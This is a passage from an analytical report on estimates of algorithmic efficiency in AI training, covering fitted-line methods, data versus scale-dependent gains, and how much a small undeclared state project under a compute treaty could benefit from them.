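4. Plot the base-10 logarithm of compute against the date and fit a straight line. If the line falls by s a year, the efficiency factor is 10^s.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the calculation. In the post on catch-up progress described earlier, Scher estimates that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on the benchmarks. The base-10 logarithm of training compute fell from 24.93 to 23.89, or by 1.04 in 0.625 years, which is a rate of 1.67 a year. The annual efficiency factor is therefore 10^1.67, or about 47×.

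The line joins only two points, so any error in the compute figures directly changes its slope. The result would be 15× a year if the true compute ratio between the two models were half as large, and about 140× if it were twice as large.

This error grows as the release dates get closer together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month for a year would be a fall of 5¹², or about 240 million times. Training methods didn't improve at that rate; the calculation treats a difference in efficiency between the two companies as a change over time. If the releases had been a year apart, the same fivefold difference would have given a rate of 5× a year.

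### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency factor in several ways. The main one uses the equation introduced earlier, C = k ln F + b. They first measured k, how much capability rises with compute, within three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), and got an average of 0.168. The models in each family share their methods and data and differ mainly in compute. They then calculated b, the quality of algorithms and data, for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The efficiency factor is exp(0.297/0.168), about 6×.

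This result is very sensitive to k, which rests on twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4× a year. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 50×. Ho and colleagues do not know why LLaMA 3.1 is different and are more suspicious of it than of the other two. When they instead took k from all models with known compute, the efficiency factor fell to between 2.7× and 3.5×. They consider this too low, because the newer models in such a comparison tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit gives compute some of the credit that belongs to the methods. (Epoch AI's later summary attributes a figure of 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×, to a regression in this paper. The regression across all models gives the much lower values.)

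They also fitted lines directly for each of ten overlapping bands of capability. The estimated fall in the compute needed ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. They put these estimates in an appendix because they had few models per band and thought the method unreliable.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The evaluation group METR has tracked it for models since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much extra compute would have produced the growth in time horizon with unchanged methods, then subtracted the compute that developers added. They attributed the remainder to better methods.

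A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that each unit of growth in compute, also in logarithms, adds about 0.45 units to the time horizon, so with unchanged methods compute would have had to grow by about 2.6 a year. If it actually grew by 1.35, or nearly fourfold, that leaves about 1.25 to be explained by better methods. Their full calculation gives 1.265, which is 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2× to 37×. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training that follows pre-training, and it uses a measure closer to useful work than a prediction score. But the 0.45 figure comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the relation between compute and time horizon appears to level off for the largest models.

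Scher's estimate, from December 2025, relies entirely on fitted lines. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, an average of about ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI. Scher fitted a line at every fifth point on the index, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The median slope corresponds to the compute needed falling 16× a year. A mean using weights Scher chose by judgement gives 57×. Other ways of filtering the data mostly gave between 10× and 100×.

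The gap between 16× and 57× comes largely from the line for a score of 45, where compute fell by 30,000× a year. Such an extreme value affects a mean much more than a median. Without that line, Scher's slopes and weights give about 25×. Scher's overall guess, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. Scher leaned lower partly because the cost of running models has fallen more slowly.

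In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent interval of roughly 2× to 50×. The estimate was meant to include post-training, and Ho indicated that the numbers were rough. Later papers have mostly reused existing measurements. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools several older estimates, including the 8.4-month halving time from the 2024 study and a nine-month one for image classifiers. The low end of its range is 1.9× a year.

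| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone, average k | combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Same paper, k from LLaMA 3.1 only | combined benchmark scale | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| Same paper, fitted lines | combined benchmark scale | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |
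| Whitfill and colleagues | length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Scher, fitted lines | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | mostly 10× to 100× |
| Scher, overall guess | catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not comparable because some are statistical intervals, some show the spread between model families or fitted lines, and those for the two overall guesses reflect personal confidence.

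The central figures may also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay from February 2026, argues this about three sources that each give about 3× or 4×: the 2024 study, a remark by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the inference-price study discussed above. The price study concerns the cost of running a model. Amodei's figure may include engineering that makes chips run closer to full speed, which saves money without reducing the number of operations. The essay attributes much of the 2024 result to a few older inventions whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

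### Few models and uncertain compute

Companies with the most capable models usually don't publish their training compute, so the datasets leave out many of the models that matter most. These gaps can make a fitted line start in the wrong place. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. The line therefore starts too high, with Grok 3, and falls too steeply. The critic whose comments on the post appear below expected missing models to matter less and, on balance, to make the estimates too low.

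Errors in the compute figures distort the result more, because step 3 above keeps only the model that has used the least compute so far. If an analyst underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model becomes a false record and pulls the line down. If the analyst overestimates it, the model usually drops out of the line. Random errors therefore tend to make progress look faster. An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200× a year, largely because of wrong entries for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

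Scher responds to the shortage of data by arguing that the alternatives have even less. The main Rosetta Stone estimate gets its value of k from twelve models, while the fitted lines draw on dozens. This is a fair point about k, but it doesn't make the lines reliable. At the top of the index, one line is fitted to only two models, released 55 days apart. The second used about 23 percent less compute, which is a 5.7× reduction when extrapolated to a full year.

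Comparing individual models gives a rough check that does not depend on fitting a line. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with compute in older GPT models, the improvement means the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

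The critical essay offers a check at a much lower level of ability. Nanochat, a small training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, produces a model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay attributes roughly 6× of this to cheaper hardware and 2.5× to better use of the chips, neither of which reduces the number of operations. This leaves about 40× for better algorithms and data, or 1.7× a year, which is lower than every central estimate in the table. However, the split is a guess by a writer with no experience of training language models, and few states would hide a cluster to build a model as weak as GPT-2.

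Ho notes that his own best guess of 10× a year looks strange over a longer period. It implies a saving of about a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are not so different. Better data may explain part of that saving. Progress may also have sped up recently, in which case 10× would describe the last few years and the earlier rate would be much lower. The 2024 study tested for an acceleration after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of one, but its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

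### Training for the test, and training that nobody counts

Developers tune models to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both exaggerate the efficiency factor. The Intelligence Index also includes tasks that require a model to use software tools. Almost nobody trained models for this in 2023, so the older models are at a disadvantage.

Scher accepts these limits but argues that people now use AI for such tasks, and that testing models on them is more informative than using a test that every model passes. Ho adjusts downward only slightly, because models that do well on benchmarks also improve elsewhere to some extent. If state A fears a hidden model that can carry out long software projects, the time-horizon estimate of 3.5× is more relevant than one based on exam questions.

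Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study leaves out its benefits, so 3× is probably too low for a project that can use every available method. Scher's analysis includes the benefits, because it uses the scores of finished models, but its compute figures generally cover only pre-training, so newer models appear to have needed less compute than they did. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, which is too little to matter much, although Grok 4 was an exception.

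A large gain that happens only once can also look like a trend. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain contributes a factor of 3.2 to each year, so removing it would reduce an estimate of 16× a year to 5×. No one knows whether the next two years will bring another gain of this size.

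Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. In the Alibaba example, the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. The newer model still needed only about a third as many operations in total, because it uses about 3 billion parameters for each token instead of 72 billion. But Scher estimates that, at market prices, its run cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The critic objected that training compute alone no longer reflects the resources a capability requires. Scher replied that the cost per task is usually small compared with the budget of anyone planning serious harm. The critic's objection matters more for B, which may want to run thousands of copies.

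### Whether all developers are equally efficient

The time term in the 2024 equation depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means that every developer in a given year, from the leading companies to a university laboratory, has equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result.

Developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the gains from those methods to the data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the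 second, although these numbers depend on how much developers differ.

The published estimate may be too high. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in controlled experiments where the methods stay fixed. The exponential rate of progress is q/β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13×, and B would need more than five years to halve the compute it needs.

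Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating, but still thinks several-fold yearly progress is likely because different methods support it. The Rosetta Stone estimate (6× a year) and the time-horizon estimate (3.5×) are the most useful for answering Whitfill. Both measure the effect of compute within model families that share the same methods, so differences between developers cannot distort that step.

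Newer evidence confirms that developers differ in how much capability they get from their compute. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which presents a language model from November, defines a measure of how much capability a training method gains from its compute. Its model scores about eight times as high as the next best in the comparison. The developers have an interest in this result, and they chose both the measure and the competitors. An eightfold gap equals nearly two years of progress at 3× a year, or eleven months at 10×. If such gaps are common, an inspector who assumes that B has only average methods could underestimate what B's hidden chips can do by a similar amount.

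### The argument over Llama 3.1 and Grok 3

The most detailed criticism of the high estimates appeared in the comments under Scher's post. The critic argued that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results, and wanted separate rates for catching up with such models. The critic also considered the spread of the slopes a warning sign, since one version of the analysis gave 1.15× a year at one capability level and 19,400× at another.

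Scher responded by removing models one at a time and refitting the lines. Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model even on the one line it starts. The line for a score of 45, which starts with Grok 3, still gave more than 3,000× a year without that model. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model, gave 16× to 26×. Scher then repeated the whole analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×.

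The critic withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result. But the critic noted that removing two data points had changed the mean considerably, and so preferred the median. The critic also agreed that 3× was too low an estimate of catch-up progress, but still expected index scores to overstate it. Scher had never been fully confident in the 57× figure.

The rerun answers the narrow question about Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, but even without Grok 3, one line still falls by more than 3,000× a year, which is not a believable rate of progress. The median summarizes these data better because it gives no extra weight to such an extreme line.

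### Testing the trend against a forecast

Scher and the critic also both predicted the lowest training compute of any model that would score 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| | Predicted training compute | 80 percent interval | Implied efficiency factor |
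|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | about 13× |

At a rate of 3×, the requirement would have fallen to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just outside the critic's interval. A clear result could have been evidence against the lowest estimates, but it would have done little to show whether Scher or the critic was right.

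The index changed before the year was over. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests that the best models had nearly mastered. This lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three more tests, removed one and gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out over many steps. On 6 August, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, so no model of any size had reached 65 on that version. Artificial Analysis dropped another test on 4 September because models had mastered it, and released another version on 7 September, three weeks before the forecast date.

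The forecast therefore cannot be fairly resolved as written. A score of 65 in September 2026 would have required a much more capable model than the same score did a year earlier. To settle it, someone would have to run the old set of tests on newer models whose training compute is known.

One result from August at least shows how much small models had improved. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. Its score was also above the best scores of January, although the index had changed since then. The leading models in January had scored 73 on the old scale, so Qwen 3.8 27B was probably well above DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

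Willison does not give the model's training compute. If it uses all its parameters for each token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used, for a considerably better model. To meet the critic's prediction of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it would have to have been trained on fewer than 2 trillion tokens. But the prediction was about the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and this model far exceeds it, so its training compute does not show how little a match would have required.

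Since 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis has also published a Progress Index, which places models from different periods on one continuous scale. Comparing models on that scale could still give an approximate answer if the index covers DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the developers of the best small models disclose their training compute.

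## Judging which efficiency gains a small undeclared project could use

Published efficiency factors describe the AI industry as a whole. Most of the models used to estimate them came from developers that bought more chips every year, hired freely and could spend openly on training data. B's secret project has a fixed stock of chips, can't recruit publicly and has to hide its purchases. Some of the measured gains appear only in large training runs, and others depend on data or research that a hidden project might struggle to obtain.

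### Gains that grow with the training run

A scale-dependent gain saves a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. The best-studied example is the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and almost all language models now use. It replaced the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer directly compares the tokens in a passage with one another.

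Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and Transformers with between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. In the results that Epoch AI reports, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the curves continue to 10²³ FLOP, the total advantage of a modern Transformer is over 20,000×, or 2.23× a year. In a late 2026 revision of the paper, the advantage rises from 7.9× to 29× within the experiments and reaches 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The yearly rate since 2012 is 2.1×.

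The advantage grows because the two loss curves have different exponents. In the revised paper, the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 falls as 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and as 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

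The extrapolation is the weak part of the estimate. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and for LSTMs below 10¹⁷, so an estimate for 10²³ extends the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older graphics processors. Nobody knows whether the power laws hold for runs a hundred thousand times larger. Even if they do, a 25 percent change in the gap between the two exponents could move the revised total from 3,360× to as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×. Over eleven years, that range is only 1.8× to 2.6× per year. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, so a well-tuned large one might do better than their curve predicts.

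Most other improvements were small. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, a newer formula inside each layer saved 1.17×, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules made less than a 5 percent difference. The savings also overlap. The separate gains from four components multiply to 3.55×, but changing all four together saved only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T because the parts don't fit each other. An inspector who multiplied the savings in published papers would overestimate how much compute B could save.

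The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352× in the revised total of 3,360×. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, contributes another 3.7×, and this gain also grows with scale. All other gains together contribute 2.6×.

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and the gain from a faster way to do this would also depend on scale. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, compared with about 2n³ for the textbook method. Outside researchers have since proved this result again, and in November OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot be lower. Matrices in training are typically thousands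 or tens of thousands of numbers wide. For n = 10,000, the textbook count is 2,000 times n^2.25, but the exponent leaves out a constant multiplier, so the new method saves operations at that size only if its multiplier is below 2,000. Earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have multipliers so large that nobody trains models with them. The new method would also have to run well on chips designed for the textbook one. It probably saves B nothing at the sizes used in training.

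### What happens as the run shrinks

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the Gundlach curves to estimate how fast efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed small. Between 2017 and 2025, as developers' runs grew, the total gain was 21,400×, a doubling about every seven months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155×, a doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

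B can't repeat that switch, because the verified model is already a Transformer. Without it, the revised figures leave a gain of about 10× from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5× a year. Gundlach and colleagues show how the choice of baseline affects the measured rate, using a series of Transformers trained with the same methods and increasing amounts of compute. The series appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. A historical rate that starts from LSTMs is therefore a poor guide to how fast B's requirement will fall.

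Future scale-dependent gains would also help B less as its target needs less compute. Suppose the verified model took 10²⁶ FLOP and a new method matches it with a third of that. Suppose also that the new method's advantage depends on scale as steeply as the Transformer's did, shrinking by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold reduction in the compute the older method would need. A second innovation of the same kind then reduces the requirement by 2.2×, and a third by 1.8×. Together, the three reduce it by about 12×, whereas they would reduce it by 27× if each saved 3×. Such innovations would save nothing for models that need less than about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

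This would be a real obstacle for a project with a hundred chips, which can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, but it would hardly affect the larger clusters that outsiders can't rule out. A run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the size in Forethought's calculation, takes one H100 about forty minutes. Forethought puts the largest current training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform slightly more than that in a year. A project of that size could use nearly every gain that declared companies use.

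Even quite small training runs keep some scale-dependent gains. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's specialised parts, so the model can have more parameters for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a flat 2× saving. Forethought cites higher estimates from two studies, 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute and is already large well below anything a treaty would prohibit.

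### Better data as the rival explanation

Measured efficiency may also have risen because developers trained on better text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues this from experience in the field. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tasks used to test models. Millidge had no detailed measurements. To test the claim, he suggested training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

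For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and the newest recipe by 3.7×. Using both reduced it by about 15× over the six years (1.57× a year), well below the 44× that multiplying the two gains would predict.

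These are tiny runs, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models. A small network has little capacity, so poor text wastes a larger share of it. A large network can absorb poor text, and strict filtering may leave so little material that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. If this is right, carefully chosen text helps less as scale increases, while the Transformer helps more. A very small project would then lose some of the gain from better designs but keep most of the gain from better data.

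The critical essay discussed earlier, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also gives data a large role. Its writer, Byrnes, estimates that apart from the Transformer, changes to the learning algorithm have saved less than 10× in compute since 2018, about 30 percent a year. For the small model that matches GPT-2, Byrnes guesses that better data contributed 8× and better learning algorithms 5×.

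| Source | Gains included | Training compute | Efficiency factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | model design and training methods, including the Transformer | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023 | 2.1× |
| Forethought | the same | fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× |
| Byrnes | learning algorithms after the Transformer | no fixed level | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | public training recipes | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24× |
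| Patel and Han | public recipes and public data | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× |

All of these rates are lower than the roughly 3× to 20× in industry-wide estimates. They leave out post-training, proprietary data and the output of stronger models, so they are closer to a lower bound than a best guess. The gain from post-training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model too weak to produce any has nothing to learn from. Forethought considers this suggestive but finds no conclusive evidence on how the gain changes with compute.

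Epoch AI thinks that both data and scale-dependence matter and that neither fully accounts for the measurements. In the year before its February 2026 review, capabilities improved although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs, and still found very fast progress. The distinction matters for B because anyone can copy a better design, but a project can't use better data without having the dataset.

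### Whether a secret project could obtain the data

Much of this training data is free. UltraFineWeb, the newest collection in Patel and Han's experiment, is public, and so is the educational web text used in the GPT-2 comparison. B's project could download both without revealing anything, since thousands of researchers do the same.

Proprietary data is harder for an ordinary competitor to get. Millidge estimates that two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had annual revenue of around a billion dollars, most of it from large AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. They also buy practice environments for AI agents, including close copies of popular websites where an agent can learn to book a room or order goods. But B can give its secret project whatever its declared project has already bought. Datasets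 are files that need no power or cooling, and copying them leaves the originals where inspectors expect them.

New data is harder to get, especially if the agreement has paused declared development. Before a pause, B can order expert data in the declared project's name. Once the pause begins, a large order for worked solutions in chemistry or cyber operations would be hard to explain, and hundreds of contractors would know about it. B could use its own civil servants and soldiers instead, but it would have to tell more people. The secret project would therefore start with nearly all the declared project's data but improve it more slowly. The output of stronger models could also replace much of the expert labour.

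An undeclared project that wants only one particular capability needs much less data. Millidge defines high-quality data as data that resembles the tasks people care about, so the project could collect examples from the relevant field and ignore the rest.

### How new methods would reach the project

A small undeclared project could most easily get efficiency gains from published research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations, all described in papers or technical reports, that were used in pre-training two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Only five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and that share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek built a leading open model largely from methods that others had developed and published.

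Developers who release open models often add practical details, such as the model's settings, the order of its training data and the failures during development. Patel and Han found a complete public recipe for every year they studied, and B's engineers could follow those recipes too. A hidden project can therefore use published methods almost as soon as everyone else, even if it publishes nothing itself.

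However, leading companies withhold a good deal of information. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its unpublished methods would help developers that are behind it.

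Researchers who change employers can still take those methods with them, and their knowledge of which approaches failed is just as useful. If B moves staff from its declared laboratory to the secret one, colleagues and foreign collaborators may notice that well-known researchers have stopped publishing. A spy could also steal a training method, which may fit in a few pages of notes. But a spy with access to a laboratory's code may also be able to steal the weights of its best model, and B would then not need to train an equivalent one. How much unpublished knowledge spreads in these ways is difficult to measure. Epoch AI observes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, so in that case secrecy did not give the leader a long advantage.

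B also has to make the methods work on its own machines. Byrnes describes a constant stream of optimisations for particular chips, such as FlashAttention, a routine that made some training setups three times as fast. These optimisations let a fixed stock of chips perform more operations, but a cluster that already reaches 40 percent of its peak speed can improve by at most 2.5×, and only in theory. A hidden project has the small advantage that its engineers don't have to redo this work every year, because its hardware doesn't change.

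### Research with a limited number of chips

If declared laboratories stop publishing or stop working, B has to find new methods itself. Barnett's catalogue gives some idea of how much compute that takes. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips. The table gives six examples and adds the time H100s would need at 40 percent of peak speed.

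| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the published experiments | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | divides text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | one H100 for about 6 hours |
| AdamW | adjusts the weights during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | one H100 for about 12 hours |
| Transformer | replaces the LSTM | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | one H100 for about 28 hours |
| RMSNorm | keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | one H100 for about 4 days |
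| FlashAttention | speeds up comparisons between tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | one H100 for about 18 days |
| ZeRO | spreads a large model over many chips | negligible | about 50 H100s, briefly |

Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations if nobody had been allowed to use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Capping hardware at the speed of eight H100s would also have left about half possible. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run.

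Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.5× a year and the combined speed of the hardware grew 2.1×. If this continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of a thousand H100s. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that many operations in three days, while a cluster of 100 would need more than nine months.

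These figures leave out a lot of work, including failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also don't cover closed models. On the other hand, they show how much compute researchers used when they had plenty, and a team with less might stop unpromising experiments sooner. Barnett therefore doesn't treat them as the minimum compute needed.

The share of innovations that fit under a compute cap also gives each innovation equal weight, although a few account for most of the compute savings. The Transformer is one of those few, and its published experiments would fit on a single modern chip. Chinchilla scaling is another, but Byrnes argues that finding the mistake it corrected required a series of very large training runs. A small team could therefore have discovered the Transformer but would probably have missed Chinchilla scaling.

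Scale-dependent methods are harder for a small project to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment and become valuable only at larger scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on other ideas that look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. A hidden project with 10,000 chips can test a few ideas at full size, but each test takes chips away from training the model it is supposed to produce. It can avoid these tests by copying a method that a declared company has already tested at scale. An agreement that stops large declared training runs would therefore also deprive the hidden project of those test results.

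### AI agents as researchers

AI systems now do part of this research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate in October 2026, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3× to 3×, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR also observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of this because parts of METR's assessment are redacted.

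A faster pace greatly increases the efficiency factor because gains compound, so fitting two years of progress into one squares the annual factor. At 1.7 times the normal speed, a factor of 3× a year becomes 3^1.7, or about 6.5×, and 10× becomes about 50×. These figures are upper bounds on what METR's estimate implies for training efficiency, since METR measured overall growth in capabilities, part of which comes from additional chips.

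OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by the autumn agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

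Agents seem to help most where a computer can measure the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Making training code faster is the kind of work a hidden project needs. Agents seem less helpful in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Data selection is closer to speeding up code. Patel and Han mention an argument by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training data simply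 by trying many versions and testing the resulting models.

All of this uses chips. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The GPT-2 comparison above implies that an H100 rents for about $3 an hour, so $2,400 would pay for about 33 chips running around the clock. At this rate, a secret laboratory with 200 researchers would need about 6,600 H100-equivalents for its agents. In a hidden cluster of 10,000, that would leave about a third for experiments and for training the model. The number of chips needed may be considerably lower, because list prices include OpenAI's profit, but usage is also growing quickly. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August.

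More agents also produce more ideas to test, and every test needs compute. OpenAI calls compute a limit on progress that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. Epoch AI, writing about scale-dependent gains, argues that if much past progress came from larger training runs, more research effort on the same chips will achieve less than forecasts based on that progress assume. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for new data would also slow AI-driven progress but not stop it.

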